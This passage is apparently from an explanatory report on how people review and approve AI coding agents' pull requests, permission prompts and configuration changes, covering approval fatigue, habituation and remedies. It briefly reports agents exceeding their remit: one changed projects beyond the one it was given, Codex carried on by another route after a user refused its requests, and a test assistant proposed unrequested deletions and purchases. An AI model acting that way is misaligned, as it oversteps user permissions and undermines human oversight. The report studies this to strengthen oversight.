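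Approvals might have risen for reasons other than reviewers' experience, such as the date. Yu and colleagues therefore modelled approvals separately for each of 343 reviewers, using both the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed. Approval tended to rise with the number of reviews for 65% of these people, but with the date for only 46%. The two are hard to separate within one person's record because they increase together. Only changes in a reviewer's pace distinguish them, and half of the 400 people had 17 reviews or fewer.

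The median number of changed lines hardly moved from month to month, so reviewers weren't simply getting shorter diffs. But size is a rough guide to difficulty. A hundred lines from an agent in July may have been better written or better tested than a hundred lines from January.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient towards everyone. This comparison is by month and doesn't follow individuals, but it is good evidence that something changed specifically for agents, possibly the reviewers' attitude to them or the quality of their work.

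People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, about 9 or 10 points each. This similarity might suggest that the reviewers changed, but the agents all received updates during 2025, so they could also have improved together.

### Habituation, workload or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have habituated and inspected less after a run of approvals that seemed to go well. They may have approved more because their backlog was growing. Or they may have learned, correctly, that agents' changes were usually sound.

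The records give some support to the workload explanation. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a growing backlog. But this doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, and longer waits were associated with only slightly more approvals, which could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers' trust could be justified even if the agents haven't improved. The reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and how to describe those tasks, and so got better work from the same agent.

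The approval records can't show whether a reviewer's later approvals were correct. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of their first 100 agent changes and 42 of their last 100. If 30 of the first hundred changes and 45 of the last hundred were sound, every approval could have been correct. If only 30 were sound each time, at least 12 of the later approvals were mistaken. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved. A researcher could assess quality by having experts inspect a sample of approved changes from each tenth, or by tracing later bugs back to the changes that caused them.

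In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, in order to compare agents with people. They examined 2,275 merged pull requests from each group, all from popular Python projects, and found that agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. On this evidence, accepting agents' work was not an obvious mistake.

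The same researchers found that projects merged a fairly stable share of agents' pull requests over time, which is a little surprising if reviewers were approving more and more of them. Both could be true, because a project can merge a change that nobody has formally approved, and reviewers may approve sooner without changing which pull requests are eventually merged. Neither result tracks individual reviewers, so neither shows whether their later approvals were worse than their earlier ones.

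### What the fall in comments adds

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because of how reviewers' comments changed. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect as deeply as before. But the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

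The fall in comments is weaker evidence of less careful reading than it looks, because it partly reflects the rise in approvals. Someone who submits a review without approving usually has something to say about the code, whereas an approval often needs no comment. If approvals never carried inline comments and all other reviews carried 1.4 on average, the shift towards approvals would lower the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, nearly the whole of the fall, even if everyone read as closely as before. Some approvals surely do carry comments, so the shift probably explains less than this.

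Comments are also only a rough guide to how hard a reviewer looked, because a reviewer who reads better code with the same care will find less to say about it. Even a real fall in effort wouldn't prove that anyone had become careless, since a reviewer whose trust is justified has a good reason to spend less time on agents' changes and more on riskier work.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 inline comments from the same records and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments as they went on, but not the vaguer ones that might be expected if they were going through the motions. Comments averaged about 18 words in both the first and last tenths, and later ones referred to specific pieces of code, asked questions and called for changes about as often as earlier ones. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a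 team that watched the wording for signs of habituation would probably notice it too late.

Habituation among these reviewers is therefore plausible but unproven. Precautions such as rotating reviewers, which Yu and colleagues recommend, may still be worthwhile if wrongly approving a change would do serious harm.

### How much review agents' changes receive

Other studies compare agents' changes with people's but do not follow reviewers over time. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) divided pull requests from more than 2,000 public projects into three groups: those a person submitted with an AI agent's help, those an agent submitted from its own account, and those people wrote without an agent. The table combines the paper's figures for contributors with different amounts of earlier work on the project.

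| Pull requests from | Merged | Merged ones with no comment or review from anyone else | Comments per merged pull request | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with an agent | 81% | 79% | 0.3 | 10 hours |
| An agent alone | 55% | 2% | 3.3 | 2.4 days |
| A person alone | 83% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 days |

Changes people made with an agent went through much faster and with far less discussion than changes people made alone. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used agents for easier tasks, which would need less review, but they did not test this.

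The way these records count reviews may also partly explain why nearly all the changes that agents submitted alone have a human comment or review, while most of those that people submitted with an agent have none. Suppose the owner of the gift-card shop asks an agent for a fix and reads the diff carefully. If the agent submits the pull request from its own account, the owner's comments count as review by someone else. If the owner submits it, the same reading isn't recorded, and the change appears unreviewed. The 79% of changes with no recorded second opinion lacked that protection, but someone may still have read some of them.

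Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a different pattern by looking only at projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to receive some kind of review (71% against 65%), but other AI systems did much of this reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person was almost the same, at about 30% for agents' changes and 31% for people's.

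About a quarter of people's comments on AI agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's changes. Duma and colleagues therefore warn against using the number of reviews to measure human oversight.

### Fewer questions, longer conversations

The content of the comments gives a better idea of whether reviewers are trying to understand the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort comments from 300 projects into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. Questions aimed at understanding a change made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code, but only 17% of those on agent-written code.

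The drop in questions may mean that reviewers make less effort to understand agents' code. They may also ask less because the agent's description has already answered the question, correctly or not, or because they doubt that an agent can give its real reasons. Reviewers were also much more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking anything or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments against 12%). People might well write this way to a tool that follows instructions, even if they understand the code. The drop in questions is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how well reviewers understand the code.

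Some evidence suggests that people scrutinise AI-written code more closely. Conversations about agent-written code had 11.8% more comments than conversations in which people reviewed human-written code, but the extra comments weren't always about the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained about the offer. Khojah and colleagues also found that people looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, but they didn't measure whether this helped anyone find faults.

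Reviewers also report being stricter with some agent-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Respondents said their willingness to review such a change depended on whether it came with a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. When these were missing, some said they would audit the change closely, postpone it or reject it. These answers describe intentions, and people may be less strict at the end of a long queue. But projects in the study by Gao and colleagues did not merge 45% of agents' own pull requests, and together the two findings count against the idea that reviewers approve whatever an agent submits.

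### What a 97% approval rate means

Permission prompts appear far more often than pull requests, sometimes dozens of times in a session, and people nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. The models and the users both changed between the two posts, so the rise isn't evidence that people became more careless. Anthropic published both figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode.

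A careful approver would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requested actions are harmful, and two users each reject 30, giving both an approval rate of 97%. One rejects all 20 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones that she would rather do differently. The other rejects 30 at random and on average stops fewer than one harmful action.

The approval rate also depends on which prompts people still see. By August, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command (a command typed to the operating system). A user who turns off prompts only for safe commands will see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them will be risky. Their approval rate may fall even though they are no more careful than before.

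Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more carefully than individual actions. That may well be true, but a plan also gives users more to change than a single command does, and they may reject a sound plan because they have thought of a better one.

The approval rate doesn't show that users are overconfident, even if many of them click through without reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that tools shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. A tired user may know that they haven't checked a change, and some developers say they have grown less careful.

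### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

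Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, automatic approval does not always mean that a user has stopped paying attention.

Not every interruption is oversight, however. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons people interrupted it. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare people at different stages of use, and those who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more demanding, from the start.

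Anthropic measured both supervision and results among its own staff, which is rare. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the pattern one would expect from justified trust, but it doesn't show whether the staff still intervened when they needed to.

### How people stop noticing a warning

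The best evidence that repetition itself reduces attention comes from research on security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a form of learning. The brain builds a model of something it has seen and unconsciously compares the next sighting with that model. If the two match, the person pays less attention and relies on the model.

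In one experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five days and looked at warnings mixed with ordinary software screens. As the warnings were repeated, activity in visual areas of the brain declined and people's eyes rested on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

The second experiment tested whether people also stopped obeying the warnings. Vance and colleagues asked 102 students to install and rank three phone apps each weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. All the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

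At first, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols or animation refused 76%. This 21-point difference most likely comes from seeing a warning that never changed, since both groups had the same rules and the same wish to finish the task, and neither came to any harm from the apps. Those shared conditions may explain why even the second group became less careful.

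The students had shown that they knew which permissions to refuse, so the decline is hard to blame on ignorance. Similarly, a developer who could explain exactly what a command does might still approve it because they didn't read it, and testing their understanding would not reveal the problem.

### A dangerous command late in a session

Permission prompts closely resemble these warnings, since the box and the choices stay the same and only the request changes. In the August post, Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

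Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Everyone should have refused, so these rates can be compared with a correct answer, unlike the approval rates.

The drop fits habituation, but the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late were different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the difference existed from the start. Repetition within the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts in other software, or taken less care because the project wasn't theirs. The researchers didn't report how confident the testers were, so the result shows that testers were poor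 at detecting the command, but not whether they expected to do better.

This kind of habituation explains approval of prompts better than approval of pull requests. Every diff is different, and a reviewer may go days without seeing one from an agent, which gives attention time to recover. If the GitHub reviewers had habituated, they should have been less ready to approve just after a long break, whereas a break should have made little difference if their trust was justified. Yu and colleagues did not report whether approval changed after breaks, but the dates in their records would allow that comparison.

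## Approving commands and configuration changes

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have recognised the dangerous command from its text, but many harmful commands look ordinary because their effects depend on the system they run on. Suppose the agent working on the gift-card shop asks to run `rm -r build`, which deletes a folder called "build" and its contents. On most projects, that folder holds files a computer can regenerate in a minute. But if a colleague has stored the only copy of last year's invoices there, the same command destroys them.

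The approver can't tell which case this is by reading the command more closely. The finished diff won't help either, because teams usually set Git, the program that records versions of their code, to ignore build folders. If the invoices were deleted, the diff wouldn't show it and Git couldn't restore them. Wu and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can return to a diff later, whereas a permission prompt often comes in the middle of other work.

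Configuration changes alter settings that control software, such as a time limit or a list of who may open a file. They usually appear in a diff, often as a single line. Many teams also describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, so agents can propose changes to those too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that 9.8% of people's changes to such files broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% and 14.2% in two groups of agents' changes. A smaller share of the agents' changes were destructive (1.6% and 4.5%, compared with 8.5% of people's). Broader permissions are easy to miss because everything that worked before still works and the tests still pass.

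### Five attempts instead of two

Suppose the shop has grown and now runs three services, which are programs that send each other requests over a network. The shop's web page asks the checkout service for a total, checkout asks the delivery service for a price, and delivery asks the rates service for the courier's tariff. If a request fails, the sender tries again, up to a limit that the page, checkout and delivery all read from one shared file. The rates service has bad spells in which nine requests in ten fail, and some customers then see an error. The developer asks the agent to fix this, and it proposes a change to one line:

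```diff
- max_attempts: 2
+ max_attempts: 5
```

The change does what the developer asked. During a bad spell, 43% of customers saw an error under the old limit, and almost none do under the new one. An approver who tested it would see it work.

The new limit causes trouble when the rates service stops completely, because the attempts multiply at each step. Under the old limit, the page calls checkout twice, checkout calls delivery twice each time, and delivery calls rates twice for each of those four requests, so rates receives eight requests from a single customer. Under the new limit, it receives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. With n attempts at each of k steps, the last service can receive up to nᵏ requests.

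The table shows that a trial would give little warning. If each request to the rates service fails independently with probability p, the service receives an average of (1 − p^(n³)) / (1 − p) requests per customer.

| Share of requests that fail | Requests per customer, limit of 2 | Requests per customer, limit of 5 | Customers who see an error, limit of 2 | Customers who see an error, limit of 5 |
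|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10.0 | 43% | Almost none |
| 99% | 7.7 | 71.5 | 92% | 28% |
| 100% | 8 | 125 | 100% | 100% |

In every row but the last, customers see fewer errors with the higher limit, and it adds a lot of load only when nearly everything fails. With 100 customers a second, if the rates service stopped completely, it would receive 800 requests a second under the old limit and 12,500 under the new one, ignoring any pauses between attempts. If the service can handle 2,000 a second, it could restart under the first load, but the second might keep crashing it.

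To foresee this, the approver would need to know which programs read the shared file, how they call one another and how much load the rates service can handle, none of which is in the diff. With the faulty delivery cache, the approver could have spotted the missing weight in the lines on the screen. An approver could correctly explain, step by step, how the retry limit works for one service and never think of the other two. Changing the limit back is quick, but the shop won't recover the orders it lost in the meantime.

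In large companies, perhaps nobody has all of this information. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Change*, a study at the Dutch bank ING, that companies with many interdependent services lack a complete view of how these relate, which makes it hard to predict when a change will cause an incident. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two such failures in late 2025. A change to database permissions caused the first, in November. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* recounts the second, in which Cloudflare staff were releasing a security fix that caused an error in an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off with a switch that applied everywhere at once, which triggered a bug that produced errors across the network. Both outages show that experienced staff can misjudge a setting that looks harmless, though AI proposed neither change.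 Cloudflare responded by requiring gradual releases for configuration changes, as it already did for new versions of its software.

### A database deleted with its owner's agreement

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers courses on data and machine learning. In early 2026 he agreed to a command from Claude Code that deleted the site's live database, and he described what happened in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

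The command was for Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of everything it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there.

Grigorev was setting up a second project on a new laptop and wanted it to share parts of the existing system. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he declined. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began creating a hundred items when he expected five or six. He had told Claude to skip permission prompts, and some of the new items already existed by the time he worked out what was wrong. He stopped Claude and asked it to delete only the new items, leave the live system alone and show him a list first.

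While Claude was cleaning up, Grigorev copied over a compressed archive containing the old state file. Claude unpacked the archive into the folder where Terraform was working, so Terraform's record now listed the live site. Grigorev didn't notice, and when Claude suggested `terraform destroy` as a quicker way to finish, he thought it made sense.

He knew what the command does, since he teaches Terraform. He was mistaken about what the state file contained at that moment, and reading the command more carefully would not have corrected that. A reader commented on his account of the incident in his newsletter, alexeyondata, asking whether it would still have happened with an automatic check before sensitive operations. He replied that it most likely would have, because he had seen the agent run the command and "was fine with it".

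He was also wrong about his backups. He stayed calm when the site went down because he knew that Amazon's cloud service copied the database every night. He did not realize that deleting the database would also delete those copies. Amazon had kept one that he could not see, and its staff made it available after about a day.

Grigorev resembles Priya, who believed she understood the cache, more than Tom, who knew he didn't. He says he was confident that the clean-up would not touch the live system, and he still counts "overconfidence in my Terraform skills" among his problems. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "over-relied on the AI agent". He made these judgments after he knew the outcome, and nobody had asked him beforehand how sure he was. But his belief about the state file was false, and a test of his Terraform knowledge would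 not have exposed it.

Companies usually reveal much less about what the person believed. Amazon said in March 2026 that one recent outage on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It blamed the damage on systems that let one mistake spread too far, and denied that AI-written code was involved in any of the outages under discussion. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the phrase disappeared before the meeting about them. We can't tell from either account whether the engineer checked the advice, doubted it or understood what following it would do.

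Press reports linked an outage in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, so it is sometimes cited as another such case. Amazon blames access controls that someone had misconfigured, and its statement doesn't mention anyone approving an action.

### Risk ratings for changes at banks

One owner's story can't show how often approvers misjudge such changes. No published study appears to have measured approvers' calibration on configuration or infrastructure changes, whether people or AI proposed them.

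The closest substitute is the account in *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) of how the Royal Bank of Canada approves changes to its computer systems. Staff who request a change fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk rating. Approvers then review the request, looking up what depends on the system and whether it has failed before. About four approvers reviewed each request, and a review took 10 minutes on average. The questionnaire had flagged only about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents.

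This apparent overconfidence may have another explanation. Requesters who knew the scoring rules could adjust their answers to get a low rating, so the ratings don't necessarily show what the requesters believed. The ratings also came from requesters, and the approvers' own judgments were not recorded.

Incidents are also rare, so a low risk rating is usually right. At ING, Kapel and colleagues traced serious incidents to about 2.4% of 175,000 changes made in a year. At that rate, someone who called every change safe with 98% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated without catching any harmful ones. The Royal Bank of Canada's figure is therefore evidence that people were poor at telling safe changes from harmful ones, but it is little evidence of whether they were overconfident.

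Some of the risk was predictable from information the bank already had. Arulpragasam and colleagues trained a model on records of past incidents, similar earlier changes and the links between systems. In a test, it flagged 22 of 35 changes that caused incidents. The comparison with the questionnaire is incomplete because they don't report how many harmless changes the questionnaire flagged, but it suggests that requesters and their forms left out important facts.

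An official report on an outage at Optus, an Australian phone company, criticised a similar judgment. According to Surfing Complexity's *Verizon outage report predictions*, staff had classified the risk of the firewall upgrade that triggered the outage as "no impact". That category leaves no room to record doubt, so it doesn't show whether the staff who chose it had any.

### Careful code reviewers at the permission prompt

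If actions are harder to judge than code, approvers have reason to review them more carefully. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

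Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, not much lower than the 67% among other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize what they approve.

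Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice such as passwords written into code, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were aware of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more such approvals than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

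Hearing about an incident is unlikely to have made people careless. More plausibly, developers who let agents do more have also seen more go wrong, or they rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. Developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which came first. They do give reason to doubt that stories like Grigorev's will be enough to make approvers check more carefully.

Half of the developers in the sample said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more tiring were slightly more likely to say this.

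These answers describe habits, and Wu and colleagues are careful not to call them mistakes. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, and the survey didn't cover which actions developers had already allowed in their settings. Some of these developers may also have known, like Tom, that they were taking a chance. Developers who review code carefully may be the most at risk of overconfidence. After reading every line, they could easily feel that they know what the agent did, even though some of its actions didn't appear in the code. The survey didn't measure whether they felt this way.

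### Claiming to understand what agents do

Salerno and colleagues came closer to measuring it by asking practitioners how well they understood agents' behaviour. Of the 115 people in their survey, 73.0% said fully, 24.3% partially and 0.9% not at all, and the rest were unsure. In almost half of the 18 interviews held before the survey, practitioners described partial understanding or none.

This may be an example of the illusion of explanatory depth, which usually breaks down when people have to explain how something works. Interviewees were asked to explain how the agent works, while survey respondents only had to tick a box. One interviewee began to answer and concluded that they understood only the output and "observable things". Another knew the principles of machine learning but not how their code editor applied them.

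The two samples don't support that reading, however. They contain different people, recruited in different ways. Survey respondents chose from fixed options, whereas the researchers sorted interviewees into levels based on what they said. "Understanding" could also mean following what the agent did in one group and knowing how it decides in the other. Because there were only 18 interviewees, the interview figure is also imprecise. If "almost half" means eight people, the true share among practitioners like them could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%, a range that includes the survey's 25%. Salerno and colleagues also warn against comparing how common an answer was in the two groups.

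Of the survey's 115 respondents, 73.0% claimed full understanding and 62.6% said they doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 said both. These answers can be consistent, because a person who understands agents well knows that their reports can be false. One respondent wrote that they understood the technical setup but sometimes doubted the agent's claims and would step in. But even full understanding of how agents behave in general is of little use to an approver who can't tell what a particular agent is about to do.

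One interviewee approved an action that did something other than what they expected. The same person once refused several requests from the agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with those refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

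The answers about attention also depended on the question. Of the 107 people who went on to the questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but only 47.7% said they read them carefully. A third said they skimmed them. Many concentrated on part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

Most respondents said they adjusted their care to the risk, with 76.6% checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely and 98.1% more willing to grant read-only access. That is a reasonable rule for avoiding damage, but the type of action is a rough guide to the harm it can do. A file that an agent only reads may contain a password, and no later command can take the password back once the agent's provider has received it.

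### Feeling in control of an agent

People approve actions they never asked for, even when the approval prompt describes them in plain words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them.

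One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. Together they received 238 requests that went beyond the task and approved 96 (40.3%).

| Action beyond the task | Approved by those asked every time |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
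| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Without the call to the airport, the group's average approval rate falls to 32%. Some people may have welcomed the call or the insurance even though nobody had asked for either, and for them approving it was not an error. It is harder to explain why a third agreed to permanently delete a document that had nothing to do with the trip.

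A second group saw only the requests that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven extra actions. They approved 46%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 67% of the extra actions that came back to them. Some of these people had said before the simulated day began that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that came up.

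Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between groups. But those who set rules stopped only 40% of the extra actions, while those who decided every case stopped 60%. Yan had added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was similar among those assigned at random. People's sense of control therefore didn't indicate how well they were protected. The feeling had some basis, because the assistant had asked and they had answered. It would mislead them only if they took it as a sign that no unwanted actions had got through.

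The 40% does not estimate how often developers approve harmful commands, because Yan's participants had no technical training, no real money or messages at stake, and only 18 decisions to make. A developer who could lose a live database may well take more care. The 40% is also well below the 93% of prompts that Claude Code users accepted, but most of those prompts were presumably harmless, while Yan's figure covers only actions beyond the task.

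In another way, Yan's participants had an easier job. They knew the day's tasks, and each request named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, so they had enough information to spot an action that didn't belong. Someone approving `terraform destroy` or a new retry limit often lacks the facts needed to tell what it will do. Technical skill helps people read the command, but it would have helped Grigorev only if he had also checked the state file. The finding most likely to apply to developers is therefore the gap between feeling in control and being protected, because being asked for approval can make them feel in charge whether or not they understand what they are approving.

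## Ways to make approvers test their understanding

A remedy for overconfidence can lower an approver's confidence, raise their accuracy, or both. In the invented example of ten changes, Asha was right seven times but averaged 90% confidence. If she became 20 points less sure of every decision, her confidence would match her accuracy, but she would still approve two faulty changes. Lower confidence would help only if it led her to check again, and because it dropped equally for every decision, she wouldn't know which ones to recheck. If she learned to catch those two faults instead, she would be right nine times in ten, and her 90% confidence would be justified.

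Most studies of ways to make people test their understanding have used students or members of the public. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested explanation prompts or comprehension questions on people reviewing pull requests.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

The idea of making people think before they accept advice predates coding agents. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment as a person decides, such as a checklist or a doctor's deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

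Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, and it identified the ingredient correctly three times in four. Two designs showed the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

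When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing design (d = 0.36). The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27% (d = 0.66). But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm from bad advice.

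Accuracy across all the questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, participants probably did slightly worse when it was right, by about five points if the averages are a fair guide. An approver who reacted the same way would catch more faulty changes but reject more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if approving a faulty change does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

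Buçinca and colleagues report that people rated the most effective designs lowest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, it improved their complete answers by d = 0.57, compared with 0.15 for others.

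An untested version for code review could hide the diff until the approver writes down which files the fix should touch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the meal experiment doesn't establish the same effect in software review, and that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text to get past such a step. Too much disruption can also increase mental effort and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

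### Explaining a change before applying it

An approver who explains a change in their own words may find a step they can't explain. This could help someone like Priya, who wrongly believed she understood the delivery cache.

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) built an explanation step into a code editor and tested it with 78 novice programmers. They had 90 minutes to build a course enrollment web application. One group worked without AI, another could apply AI-written code with a click, and a third had to explain the AI's code before applying it. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and kept the code locked until the score reached 3, which required explaining how the parts interact. It showed guiding questions after each failed attempt. Participants in this group needed 2.4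 attempts on average, and 62% of the rejected explanations just repeated the AI's prompt or the names in the code.

The researcher then switched off the AI and introduced a fault that made newly added courses vanish when the page reloaded. Each group had 26 people. Within 30 minutes, 16 of those who had explained their code fixed the fault, compared with 6 of those who had used AI freely and 18 of those who had worked without it. Explaining took a median of 14 minutes, while people with unrestricted AI finished the task in 48 minutes on average. At first, 72% of those who had to explain their code called the step annoying or an obstacle.

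The benefit may be smaller for other faults, because the planted fault was in code that the editor had prompted participants to explain. That code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the application keeps track of. The guiding questions also taught participants about the code, and the extra time spent on it may have helped by itself. The experiment measured later repairs, not whether people rejected faulty changes or judged their own understanding better.

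Without feedback, explaining may mostly lower approvers' confidence in general, as it did in the experiments with household devices, rather than show them what to check.

### Predicting a result and answering questions

An approver who predicts a result before seeing it can compare the two, which can expose a fault in the change as well as a gap in understanding. If Priya has looked up the courier's prices and written down £18 for a 20 kg parcel, a result of £4 is obviously wrong. Her prediction would take a minute or two, but nobody has measured how long this takes in code review.

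*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways of making students engage with AI-written code. In one, students traced the code line by line and predicted the values of variables. These students later averaged 54.1 when writing similar programs without AI, compared with 31.5 for students who were only given code and an explanation. With only 10 or 11 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Some students complained that there were too many steps and that they couldn't skip easy parts.

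In a second experiment, with 42 students, the researchers compared prediction with a technique in which students described what each step should do before seeing its code. Describing the steps brought students' view of their own coding ability closer to their actual ability than prediction or plain code did. This is rare evidence that a remedy can improve self-judgment, though it concerns the ability to write similar code, not decisions about a finished diff. In the first experiment, an earlier version of the technique raised the average task time from about 10 minutes to 15.

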